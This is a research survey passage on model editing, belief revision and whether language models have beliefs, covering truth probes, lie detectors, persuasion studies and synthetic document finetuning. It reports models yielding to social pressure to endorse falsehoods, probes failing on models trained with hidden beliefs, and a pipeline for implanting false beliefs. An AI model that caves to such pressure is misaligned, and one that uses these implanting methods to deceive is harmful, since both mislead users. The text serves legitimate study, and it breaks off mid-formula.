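A language model cannot rewrite its own weights, but a researcher can change them so that the model places the Space Needle in London. The model may then have a new belief, but that alone does not mean that it revised the old one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Hase and colleagues, lists twelve open problems. Five concern what an edit should achieve, three concern the tests that researchers use, and four concern the assumption that models have editable beliefs. The journal version lists thirteen problems in the same three groups.

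Good tests are hard to build even for simple facts. Suppose biologists discover a new species and a researcher edits a model to treat it as a vertebrate. The model should then change its credence that the animal is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Nearly all existing tests replace a true answer with a false one, as the Space Needle edit does, whereas developers usually want to correct mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting an error, so success on these tests may be a poor predictor of how well a method corrects errors.

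### An edit without a source

Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so and how they know. An edit to a model's weights supplies the claim with no speaker, source or evidence, and people rely on all of these when they decide how much to change their minds.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.001 that the tower is in London, and an acquaintance tells her that it is. She thinks he would say this with probability 0.99 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence should be

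(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

She should still think the tower is probably somewhere else. A standard edit pushes the model's probability for "London" close to 1, and nothing in the edit could justify such a jump.

Whether the model should accept a claim also depends on the claim's source. Developers want a model to accept their corrections, however surprising. They also want it to doubt a user who insists on a falsehood, and to resist an attacker who trains it further to remove its safeguards. Hase and colleagues note that chatbots already reject some false claims that users press on them and accept others. Tests of editing do not distinguish claims that a model should accept from claims that it should resist, so a model that sensibly resisted the Space Needle edit would fail them.

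Even when a new fact comes from a trusted source, it may not settle which other beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. The consequences are even harder to work out for stranger edits, such as making the model believe that the moon is made of cheese. In that case, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and called it rock, or some other part of the story might have to change. Researchers would like to test their methods on such cases, but nobody can say what the right answers would be.

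### Three explanations for a failed edit

Hase and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why an edited model might write that the Space Needle is in London but book a flight to Seattle to visit it. The editing method may have changed one response and little else. The model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, however they change. Or it may be modelling its pretraining text, in which travellers to the Space Needle go to Seattle, without aiming to be consistent. Post-training rewards truthful answers to some extent, but nobody knows how far it replaces the aim of matching the data.

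Comparing different ways of giving a model the same claim can partly separate these causes. In tests by Cohen and his co-authors, LLaMA drew many inferences from a claim in its prompt that it missed after a ROME edit, which suggests that the editing method caused much of the failure. But a model that only continues text plausibly could also do well with a prompt that begins "Imagine that", because stories usually stay consistent with their premises. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the second cause than against the third.

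### Whether training teaches a model to revise

If a model has a single set of beliefs aimed at truth, some setting of its weights should correspond to believing that the Space Needle is in London, with its other beliefs adjusted to fit. Hase and colleagues doubt that current editing methods would find that setting. These methods usually take a few training steps to make "London" more probable after a prompt, which is much the same as ordinary training on next-token prediction.

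They argue that next-token prediction doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and post-training uses a fixed set of human judgments, so neither requires the model to update its beliefs as new information about the world arrives over time. Editing is a little more training of the same kind, so it is unlikely to draw on an ability to revise beliefs that the model never had to learn.

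One weakness of this argument is that fixed text contains many examples of people changing their minds. To predict the last chapter of a detective story, a model must track how each clue changes the case against each suspect. This could teach it to update within a context, which would help explain LLaMA's results with claims in the prompt. But it would not show that the model can update sensibly when training changes its weights, which is what an edit requires.

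*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) presents some evidence that changing a model's weights can count as revising a belief. The researchers gave random aliases to famous people and trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. In the first stage, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, an answer might say that xyz was a queen. When a definition had another tag, the answers always contradicted it. An alias might be defined as Socrates, while the answers placed that person in the United Kingdom.

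The second stage contained no questions, only definitions with new aliases and new people. A third had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. The tags were therefore the only sign of which definitions to trust. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs with different random tags. The model predicted the text of both sets of definitions almost equally well, so the difference did not arise from memorising one set better.

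The effect became noticeable in a model with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It persisted even when a tag was right only 95% of the time: the model relied more on false definitions from the generally reliable source than on true ones from the unreliable source. A person who trusts a good newspaper may likewise believe its mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the effect could make models easy to mislead, since conspiracy theories that support one another might look like a reliable source.

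The researchers think the first stage may have moved the weights to a point from which later training has different effects. To check, they compared the gradients from different texts before the model had seen any of the new definitions. A definition's gradient was more similar in direction to the gradients for its matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Training on a definition with the reliable tag would therefore improve the answers more. Probes could not detect the tag in the model's activations while it answered, at least when definitions had the usual word order. So the model probably doesn't recall the source and then decide whether to believe it. If the model learns less from an unreliable source, that seems to happen earlier, when training changes the weights.

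These results count against the inference that a model trained on fixed data cannot learn a way of updating, because all the training in the experiment used fixed data. But they are a long way from showing rational revision. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They also used only artificial data. They cite a related finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that putting a fixed string before useful training documents helped a model answer questions about them. Hase and colleagues think better editing methods might use such learned abilities, although they also cite evidence that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness in documents they retrieve. An edit like the Space Needle one has no source label for the model to use.

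### Revising a belief and overwriting it

Hofweber and colleagues argue that editing a model doesn't count as revising a belief, because an edit is an external modification and not a process by which the model responds to reasons. They add that Bayesian rules for changing credences don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. People get evidence by observing the world and by learning from one another, and changing a model's weights is neither of these.

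The edit might still leave the model with a belief. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, sets a condition that the new state would have to meet. Her argument goes like this:

1. Someone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it ought rationally to revise the belief.
2. A person ought to revise a state of mind only if she can, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has.
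3. So anyone who believes something is able to revise it in response to such evidence.

Helton allows for stubborn and irrational beliefs because a person may have this ability and fail to use it. But if the person lacks the ability, their state is something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence.

Helton's main test case closely resembles an edit. Sheryl learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays, then suffers a small brain lesion whose only effect is that she can't give up this view. The market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her so, and she even comes across it on a Sunday. She still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, even though she says it is, plans around it and draws conclusions from it. She accepts that this sounds odd, but argues that suppositions and long-lasting fantasies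 can also guide what someone says, plans and infers without being beliefs.

Helton's condition concerns what a state can do once it exists, however it began. *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of her paper, describes a man who loses the judgment that it is Wednesday because lightning strikes him. Another man reads that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, falls off his chair in shock and bangs his head, which happens to erase his belief that there are no extraterrestrials. Evidence plays a part in the second case, but neither man has rationally revised anything. The Space Needle edit, like the lightning strike, is not a rational revision, but it could still produce a belief, provided that the model can later give up "London" when it is given good evidence for Seattle.

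It is less clear what would count as the model giving up the edited belief. Suppose a user shows the model a map, and the model accepts for the rest of the conversation that the tower is in Seattle. Goldstein and Levinstein would count this as responsiveness to evidence. But if the belief is the state that the edit stored in the weights, the map has overridden it for that conversation without revising it.

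Further training could change the stored state, but on Helton's account this probably wouldn't count as the model revising its own belief. She requires revision to be something the believer does, even if involuntarily, as when someone recognises a friend's voice. She also requires the believer to already have the ability to revise. Someone who could take a course in Mandarin can't yet read it, and a model that would change its answer if its developers trained it again seems to lack the ability to revise in the same way. A defender of the agent view could count the training algorithm as part of the believer, though this would be more natural for a system that kept learning from its own experience than for one whose developers decide when to train it.

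Helton's second premise is also hard to apply to language models. Sharon Ryan objected to principles of this kind with the case of someone so fond of a friend that he cannot believe she stole from him, although the evidence is overwhelming and he ought to believe it. Helton replies that her principle concerns only mechanisms and skills, whereas affection is a mental state. Without the affection, his ordinary mechanisms would let him change his mind. In a language model, the same weights hold both what it has learned about the world and the procedures it uses to process text. If an edited model kept answering "London", it would be hard to say whether a particular state was preventing revision or the model had lost the ability to revise that answer.

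Other philosophers reach a similar condition by a different route or reject it. Flores (2023), in *Why think that belief is evidence-responsive?*, argues that we use the concept of belief to pick out states that people can give reasons for and change by rational persuasion. She therefore also requires a capacity to respond to evidence, but she still counts the beliefs of animals, and beliefs that resist evidence, as genuine. A capacity can exist while something blocks it, just as a glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile. Viedge (2018), in *Defending Evidence‐Resistant Beliefs*, opposes the inference from the claim that truth governs beliefs to the claim that they must respond to evidence. Delusions are a hard case for both sides. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores 2021) explains that patients often answer contrary evidence by inventing strange explanations, and that some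 philosophers conclude from this that a belief need not respond to evidence at all.

If those philosophers are right, an edited model could believe that the Space Needle is in London even if no evidence could change that belief. They could accept this without calling the edit a revision. The dispute is about whether the resulting state is a belief, so it does not affect the comparison with lightning.

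### Two ways of expressing confidence

An edit may also need to change how strongly a model believes something. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. The model could express this by giving the title a probability of 0.8 after the words "Beyoncé's last album is", or by writing "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 1.

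Suppose a researcher wants to raise the model's confidence to 95%. If she raises the probability of the title to 0.95, the model may still go on to say that it is 80% sure. Conversely, if the model is certain to write a sentence that begins with the title and then says it is 80% sure, the title itself has a probability of 1. Anyone who looks only at that probability would think the model completely confident. Post-training encourages models to put their uncertainty into words, or to hide it, and can make their token probabilities a less accurate measure of how often they are right. Nobody knows whether a given model expresses its confidence through token probabilities or through words, so a researcher may edit the wrong one.

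Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read credence from token probabilities. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". The total is the assent probability, as(p). The replies that disagree give the dissent probability, ds(p). The model's credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

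They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The division excludes replies that avoid the question, which would otherwise make the credence look too low.

| Reply to "Is it the case that the Space Needle is in London?" | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| Other ways of agreeing | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.08 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.04 |
| Replies that avoid the question | 0.40 |

The assent probability is 0.48 and the dissent probability is 0.12, so the model's credence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.80. Using the probability of "yes" alone would give 0.42. A simpler approximation, which uses only "yes" and "no", gives 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

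Replies such as "I am sure that it is" do not count towards either total. Hofweber and colleagues want to test whether a model's statements about its own confidence match its credence, which they couldn't do if those statements helped to determine the credence. They also say that the method measures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it would fail for a model that could lie. The simulator view raises a similar problem, since a high probability of "yes" could reflect the opinion of whichever speaker the model is imitating.

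The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences are coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.6 that the tower is in London and 0.6 that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by James Joyce to explain what is wrong with that, at least for a model that aims at truth. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Wherever the tower is, these two credences score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50, which is more accurate. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

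### A comparison with an ideal Bayesian

Nobody can say exactly what a large model ought to conclude from an edit, so Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate it. They turned 100,000 facts from Wikidata into simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They made some properties depend on others, so that a person's school affected their likely occupation and their place of birth affected their likely citizenship. About a fifth of the facts depended on another known fact in this way. For each fact they generated ten sentences, at least six with the right answer and the rest possibly wrong. They also added sentences that called other sentences true or false, or that combined or modified them with "and", "or" and "not".

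They trained a model of 83 million weights on this text from scratch, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. They then built a Bayesian agent that learned from the same sentences by counting them:

p(school | person) = (1 + sentences giving that school) / (total for all schools, each counted the same way)

For an occupation, the agent considers every school the person might have attended:

p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | person)

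Suppose there are only three schools, and the text places a woman at school A six times, at B four times and at C never. The agent's credences are 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. An edit that places her at C counts as adding just enough sentences placing her there to raise the agent's credence in C to at least 0.95. That takes 227 sentences, since (1 + 227)/(13 + 227) = 0.95. If 70% of people from C are politicians, compared with 10% of people from the other two schools, the edit should raise the agent's credence that she is a politician from about 0.15 to 0.67.

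The researchers edited the language model with a method very similar to ROME and compared its answers with the agent's in 5,000 test cases. In one case, they moved the writer Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In this artificial world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the agent's before and after editing.

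| Fact tested | All edits | Edits that should change the dependent fact |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as Coates's school | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A related fact about her that may depend on it, such as her occupation | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| A different fact about someone else | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The edits almost always worked on the original sentence and rarely affected sentences about other people, but they almost never carried over to facts that should have changed as a result. For those facts, the average gap between the model's probability and the agent's grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Earlier tests of ripple effects mostly covered consequences that were certain, whereas the consequences here were only likely.

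The model also failed to connect a fact with the statement that the fact is true. Before editing, the probability it gave to an answer differed by an average of 0.40 from the probability it gave to "true" when the text presented that answer as a claim. After editing, the average difference was 0.52. A researcher who measured the model's credence by having it complete a sentence would therefore get a very different result from one who asked it to judge the claim. The second method is closer to the Minimal Assent Connection. The editing method is only partly responsible for this failure, because the model had never properly learned what the logical words meant.

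The experiment can't show that the model is as irrational as the 1% figure suggests. The agent infers Coates's occupation entirely from her school, and uses sentences about her occupation only as evidence about what people from that school tend to do. The language model's training text included about ten sentences that gave her occupation directly. A person who had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer could reasonably go on believing it after learning that she went to a different university. The agent is right about this world because the researchers supplied its rules, but the model had to infer them from the text.

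It isn't clear that the model ever learned that schools affect occupations. Four-fifths of the facts could not be predicted from anything else in its training text, so it had to memorise them, and it could have memorised the rest too. If it never learned the connection, no editing method could have made use of it. Hase and colleagues accept that their model is small and that editing might work better in a larger one. One way to check would be to add a new person to the training text, give only her school, and ask the model for her occupation. If the model could not make a sensible guess, we would learn little about the edit from its failure with Coates.

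The model had only been pretrained, on text deliberately filled with errors, so by Hofweber and colleagues' standard it had no beliefs and no obligation to be coherent. The experiment can measure how far an edited model is from an ideal believer, but on their view that distance is not a failure of rationality.

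## 2024 to 2026: standards for finding a belief in a model, and what tests found

An edited model's output can't settle whether the model internally represents the new claim as true, so some researchers have looked inside models with truth probes. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that separated true statements from false ones even on topics the probes weren't trained on, as one would expect if models represent truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probes worked on the original statements but failed when the researchers added the word "not" to them.

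### Truth probes and the word "not"

The researchers trained probes on labelled statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another topic. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers of the model.

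| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18% on the negated facts, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual probes scored above 18% but mostly below 50%. They had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

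Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program may learn to recognise grass rather than cows. Truth probes are especially prone to this because researchers can only label statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks, and a probe could be tracking any of these properties instead. If an edit moved the Space Needle to London, a probe for what most people believe would still class "The Space Needle is in London" as false, whatever the model believed.

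Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to make this sum small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe when its probabilities for the two statements don't add up to 1, and the second penalises it when they are near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on their pairs, the sum of the two terms became very small, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible for such a probe. The probe on the last layer had learned to detect the word "not", giving plain statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035.

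Later probes handle negation better. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which probes carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to harder sets of questions. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many probes also fail when a model speaks as a character with false beliefs.

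### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Even with a better probe, we would still need to know what makes the state it reads a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more reasonable it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no such state.

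Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know. A state passes if its values clearly separate true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" from false ones such as "Penguins can fly" across many such pairs, and fails if the values overlap. The standard exists because beliefs should help explain why the model does so well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts with topics the speaker is probably right about, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. For an edited model, a probe must therefore be accurate on unedited facts before its result on the edited fact about the Space Needle can be good evidence of what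 the model believes.

A coherent state roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and doesn't depend on wording. It gives nearly the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and doesn't give very different values to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences for even and odd should add up to 1. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, reports that larger models pass consistency checks on their answers more often.

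Coherence alone can't pick out belief, because many other properties are coherent too. For any claim x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

If P is "most people believe x", a state that represents "true and widely believed" satisfies this equation as well as one that represents truth.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work for every subject. A state passes if the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities also separates them for plants, and fails if the two directions are nearly at right angles. Without uniformity, success on known facts would give us no reason to trust a probe on questions that nobody can yet answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity. But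 whether a state passes depends partly on our tools, because a scattered representation could pass if researchers learned to predict where a model represents each kind of claim.

The fourth standard, use, is closest to the philosophical idea that beliefs guide action. Suppose a model is told that it is raining and asked to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher takes the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards falsehood. The state passes if the model now recommends the newspaper, but fails if it still recommends the umbrella, even if a probe can read the state accurately.

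An earlier example from the same two philosophers shows why a probe can be accurate without finding information the model uses. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are always right and depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own wrong predictions. A probe may reverse or recombine what it finds in a model in the same way.

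Testing whether a model uses a belief across many tasks is difficult, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but say opposite things.

All four standards apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether its beliefs must also be stable over time, and they hesitate to require stability when the weights change. So a state could represent a claim about the Space Needle as true before an edit and false after it, and meet all four standards both times, without settling whether the model had revised a belief.

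### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested coherence without looking at activations. They asked whether one hidden number, a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher result.

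Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to estimate how likely the event was, once as a number and twice by choosing among five answers. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets, in which a probability threshold, a ratio of costs and a bet should all lead to the same choice. The table shows what a model should do if it gives the patient a 15% chance of having the disease.

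| Screen if the probability is at least | Cost of a missed case, relative to a needless screening | Points won if the patient is ill, against one lost if not | Right choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | Don't screen; decline the bet |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Don't screen; decline the bet |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Screen; accept the bet |
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Screen; accept the bet |

For example, the bet that pays nine points is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 points on average, so the model should accept it. A single probability therefore determines all twelve choices.

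Real models are less exact, so the researchers let the hidden degree of belief z fix only the probability of each choice:

logit Pr(choice j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. For each prompt, αⱼ and βⱼ determine how high z must be before the model tends to say yes and how sharply it switches. The researchers required βⱼ to be positive so that a stronger belief could never make the matching choice less likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any behaviour.

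Smolin and Wilder estimated these values on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

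The weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent choice worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best of them, the probability the model gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. A capable model's stated confidence is therefore a fairly good guide to its decisions, at least on tasks like these.

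These results are good evidence of coherence in behaviour, but less direct evidence of uniformity, which concerns how a model represents truth internally. The rule linking z to decisions still worked when the researchers fitted it in two areas and applied it to the third, but nobody examined the internal representations. Good predictions also don't show accuracy, because a model that consistently overestimated every patient's risk could be just as predictable.

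Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the inferred belief belongs to the model's weights or to a particular conversation. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case was due to differences between passages. Answers given after one passage usually helped predict decisions made after another, but not as well as answers given after the same passage did. So part of the belief seems to come from the weights, and part seems to form during the conversation and disappear afterwards.

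### Five claims under pressure

Such a belief must also last through the conversation if it is to explain more than one reply. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this by trying to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim.

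The researchers offered no evidence for the false claims. In different prompts, they asked the model to trust the user as a friend, argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one, but not if it merely admitted some uncertainty.

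Sokol and colleagues found that each model gave way in at least one conversation. The 2025 models typically held out for three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to persuade them. In some conversations, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted Barcelona as the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Several of the 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave way later, after conceding that they could not check their own reasoning and then doubting the claim for that reason.

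The result bears on coherence, and on whether beliefs stay stable within a conversation, which Herrmann and Levinstein left open. When two of their commitments conflicted, the models kept the one they had just been persuaded to accept. In AGM terms, they gave up a deeply entrenched belief to save a barely entrenched one. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these five claims didn't work as core beliefs under these conditions, which is compatible with the models believing them in some weaker way.

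Even that conclusion needs some care, because the study counts a single failure in five conversations as giving way and doesn't report how often models failed. It also groups suspending judgment with declaring that the Earth is flat. A person who became convinced that all her sources might be corrupt could suspend judgment even if her beliefs had been stable. Nobody has put people through the same conversations. The study excluded openly hypothetical replies, but a model could have been playing along without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a sun circling overhead like a lamp, which a storyteller would also do. Asking it to plan a real flight across the Pacific in the same conversation would have been more informative.

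### Strengthening the rejected answer

Neither study intervened on a model's internal states, so neither could test for use in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) did intervene, on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave the models questions with two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France, and let them reason before answering. To see which answer was active in the reasoning, they inserted each activation into a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and checked whether the resulting text named Paris or New York. They defined an answer's dominance as the share of activations that produced its name.

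The next table shows the dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, as a median over 300 questions.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence that mentions the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
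| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A claim moved the balance much further than a neutral mention did, and a claim from a reliable source moved it further than one from Reddit. The source of a claim therefore had some effect on both models, and a standard edit to the weights doesn't supply a source.

The researchers then took an activation that produced the rejected answer and added it repeatedly while the model was reasoning. This shifted the model's final preference towards the rejected answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the change, where chance is 50%. Any such shift counted as a success, even if the model still gave its original answer.

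This is weak evidence of use. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to a prompt, but a representation of New York need not represent it as the capital of France. The sentence "The user claims it is New York, but that is wrong" would also produce activations about New York. Strengthening them might make the model more likely to write "New York" even if it doesn't represent the city as France's capital. The umbrella test is harder to pass because the altered claim and the final choice are about different things. The equivalent here would be to strengthen "London" while the model reasons about the Space Needle, then see whether it tells a visitor to bring pounds.

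In another experiment, the models saw 30 labelled examples and then had to classify how dominant an answer was in their own activations as low, medium or high. Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time and Llama 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. None of the four standards requires this ability, and people are often wrong about their own beliefs too.

### Stable behaviour and a belief of the model's own

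A simulator could pass Smolin and Wilder's test by playing one character throughout. None of their prompts asked the model to change character, so the Assistant presumably gave all 16 answers about each patient. If the Assistant has a definite opinion about the patient, one number will predict what it recommends, whether or not the model also has one.

To separate the two, a researcher would have to change the character while keeping the patient the same. She could repeat the 16 prompts with the model playing a doctor who thinks the disease is rare, and again with one who thinks it is common but screening is pointless. The first doctor should give lower probabilities, and the second should give ordinary ones but rarely recommend screening. Smolin and Wilder's method can distinguish a change in z from a change in the threshold for acting on it. If z matched the view of whichever doctor the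 model was playing, it would describe the character's belief.

But an agent could also play both doctors well. Unlike a simulator, it would have its own estimate that guides what it does outside the role, just as an actor playing a blind man still uses his sight to avoid a hole in the stage. The researcher could give the model a task outside the role, such as deciding whether to send the patient's file to a real clinic, and check which estimate it acts on. She should also look for an internal state that stays the same whichever doctor is speaking, then alter it and see whether that decision changes. If altering it changed only the doctors' lines, the state could be shared background information, like the true answers that Joshi's small models computed even when they wrote false ones.

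A simulator theorist could still say that whoever sends the file is just another character the model is playing. No single experiment can rule this out, but it becomes less convincing if the same estimate guides such decisions whichever character the model is playing.

Stability under pressure is even weaker evidence of belief. A printed almanac would pass the test that every language model failed, because no amount of argument can change its entry for the capital of Spain. But it would also still list Madrid if Spain moved its capital. A believer should resist pressure and yield to evidence, and the study by Sokol and colleagues applied only pressure. A second set of conversations, with good evidence against claims that really could change, would show whether the newer models resist evidence as well.

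The almanac, like any database that only returns stored records, would fail Smolin and Wilder's test because it has no entry for a patient nobody has described before. To pass, a system must combine the facts about a new patient and apply the result to screening decisions and bets. A hospital's risk calculator could do this for kidney disease if someone programmed in the thresholds and payoffs, and few people apart from Dennett would say that it believes the patient is ill. But the strongest language models were also predictable in games of Werewolf, where a kidney calculator would be useless.

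## 2025 to 2026: what implanted facts show about belief

Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs that their models had formed on their own. A researcher who implants a false claim knows what she tried to change, so she can check whether the model treats that claim like the rest of what it has learned. In 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues described a method for this, synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that take the claim to be true. They counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaved in line with the claim, and by that standard they could insert all but the most implausible claims. They also tried the method as a safety tool, for example to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

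A model might behave this way without really believing the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore proposed measuring belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They call a belief deep if it affects the model's work on related tasks, survives scrutiny and argument, and has an internal representation like that of a known truth.

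### How synthetic document finetuning works

The researcher begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One false claim was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. The description has to specify what else would be different, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. The Space Needle edit leaves such details unspecified.

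A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, at a cost of roughly $80.

The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the models brought up the implanted fact where it did not belong. One model, which had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

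In the last step, the model learns to predict the documents as it would in pretraining. If m is the marker and x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a document, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

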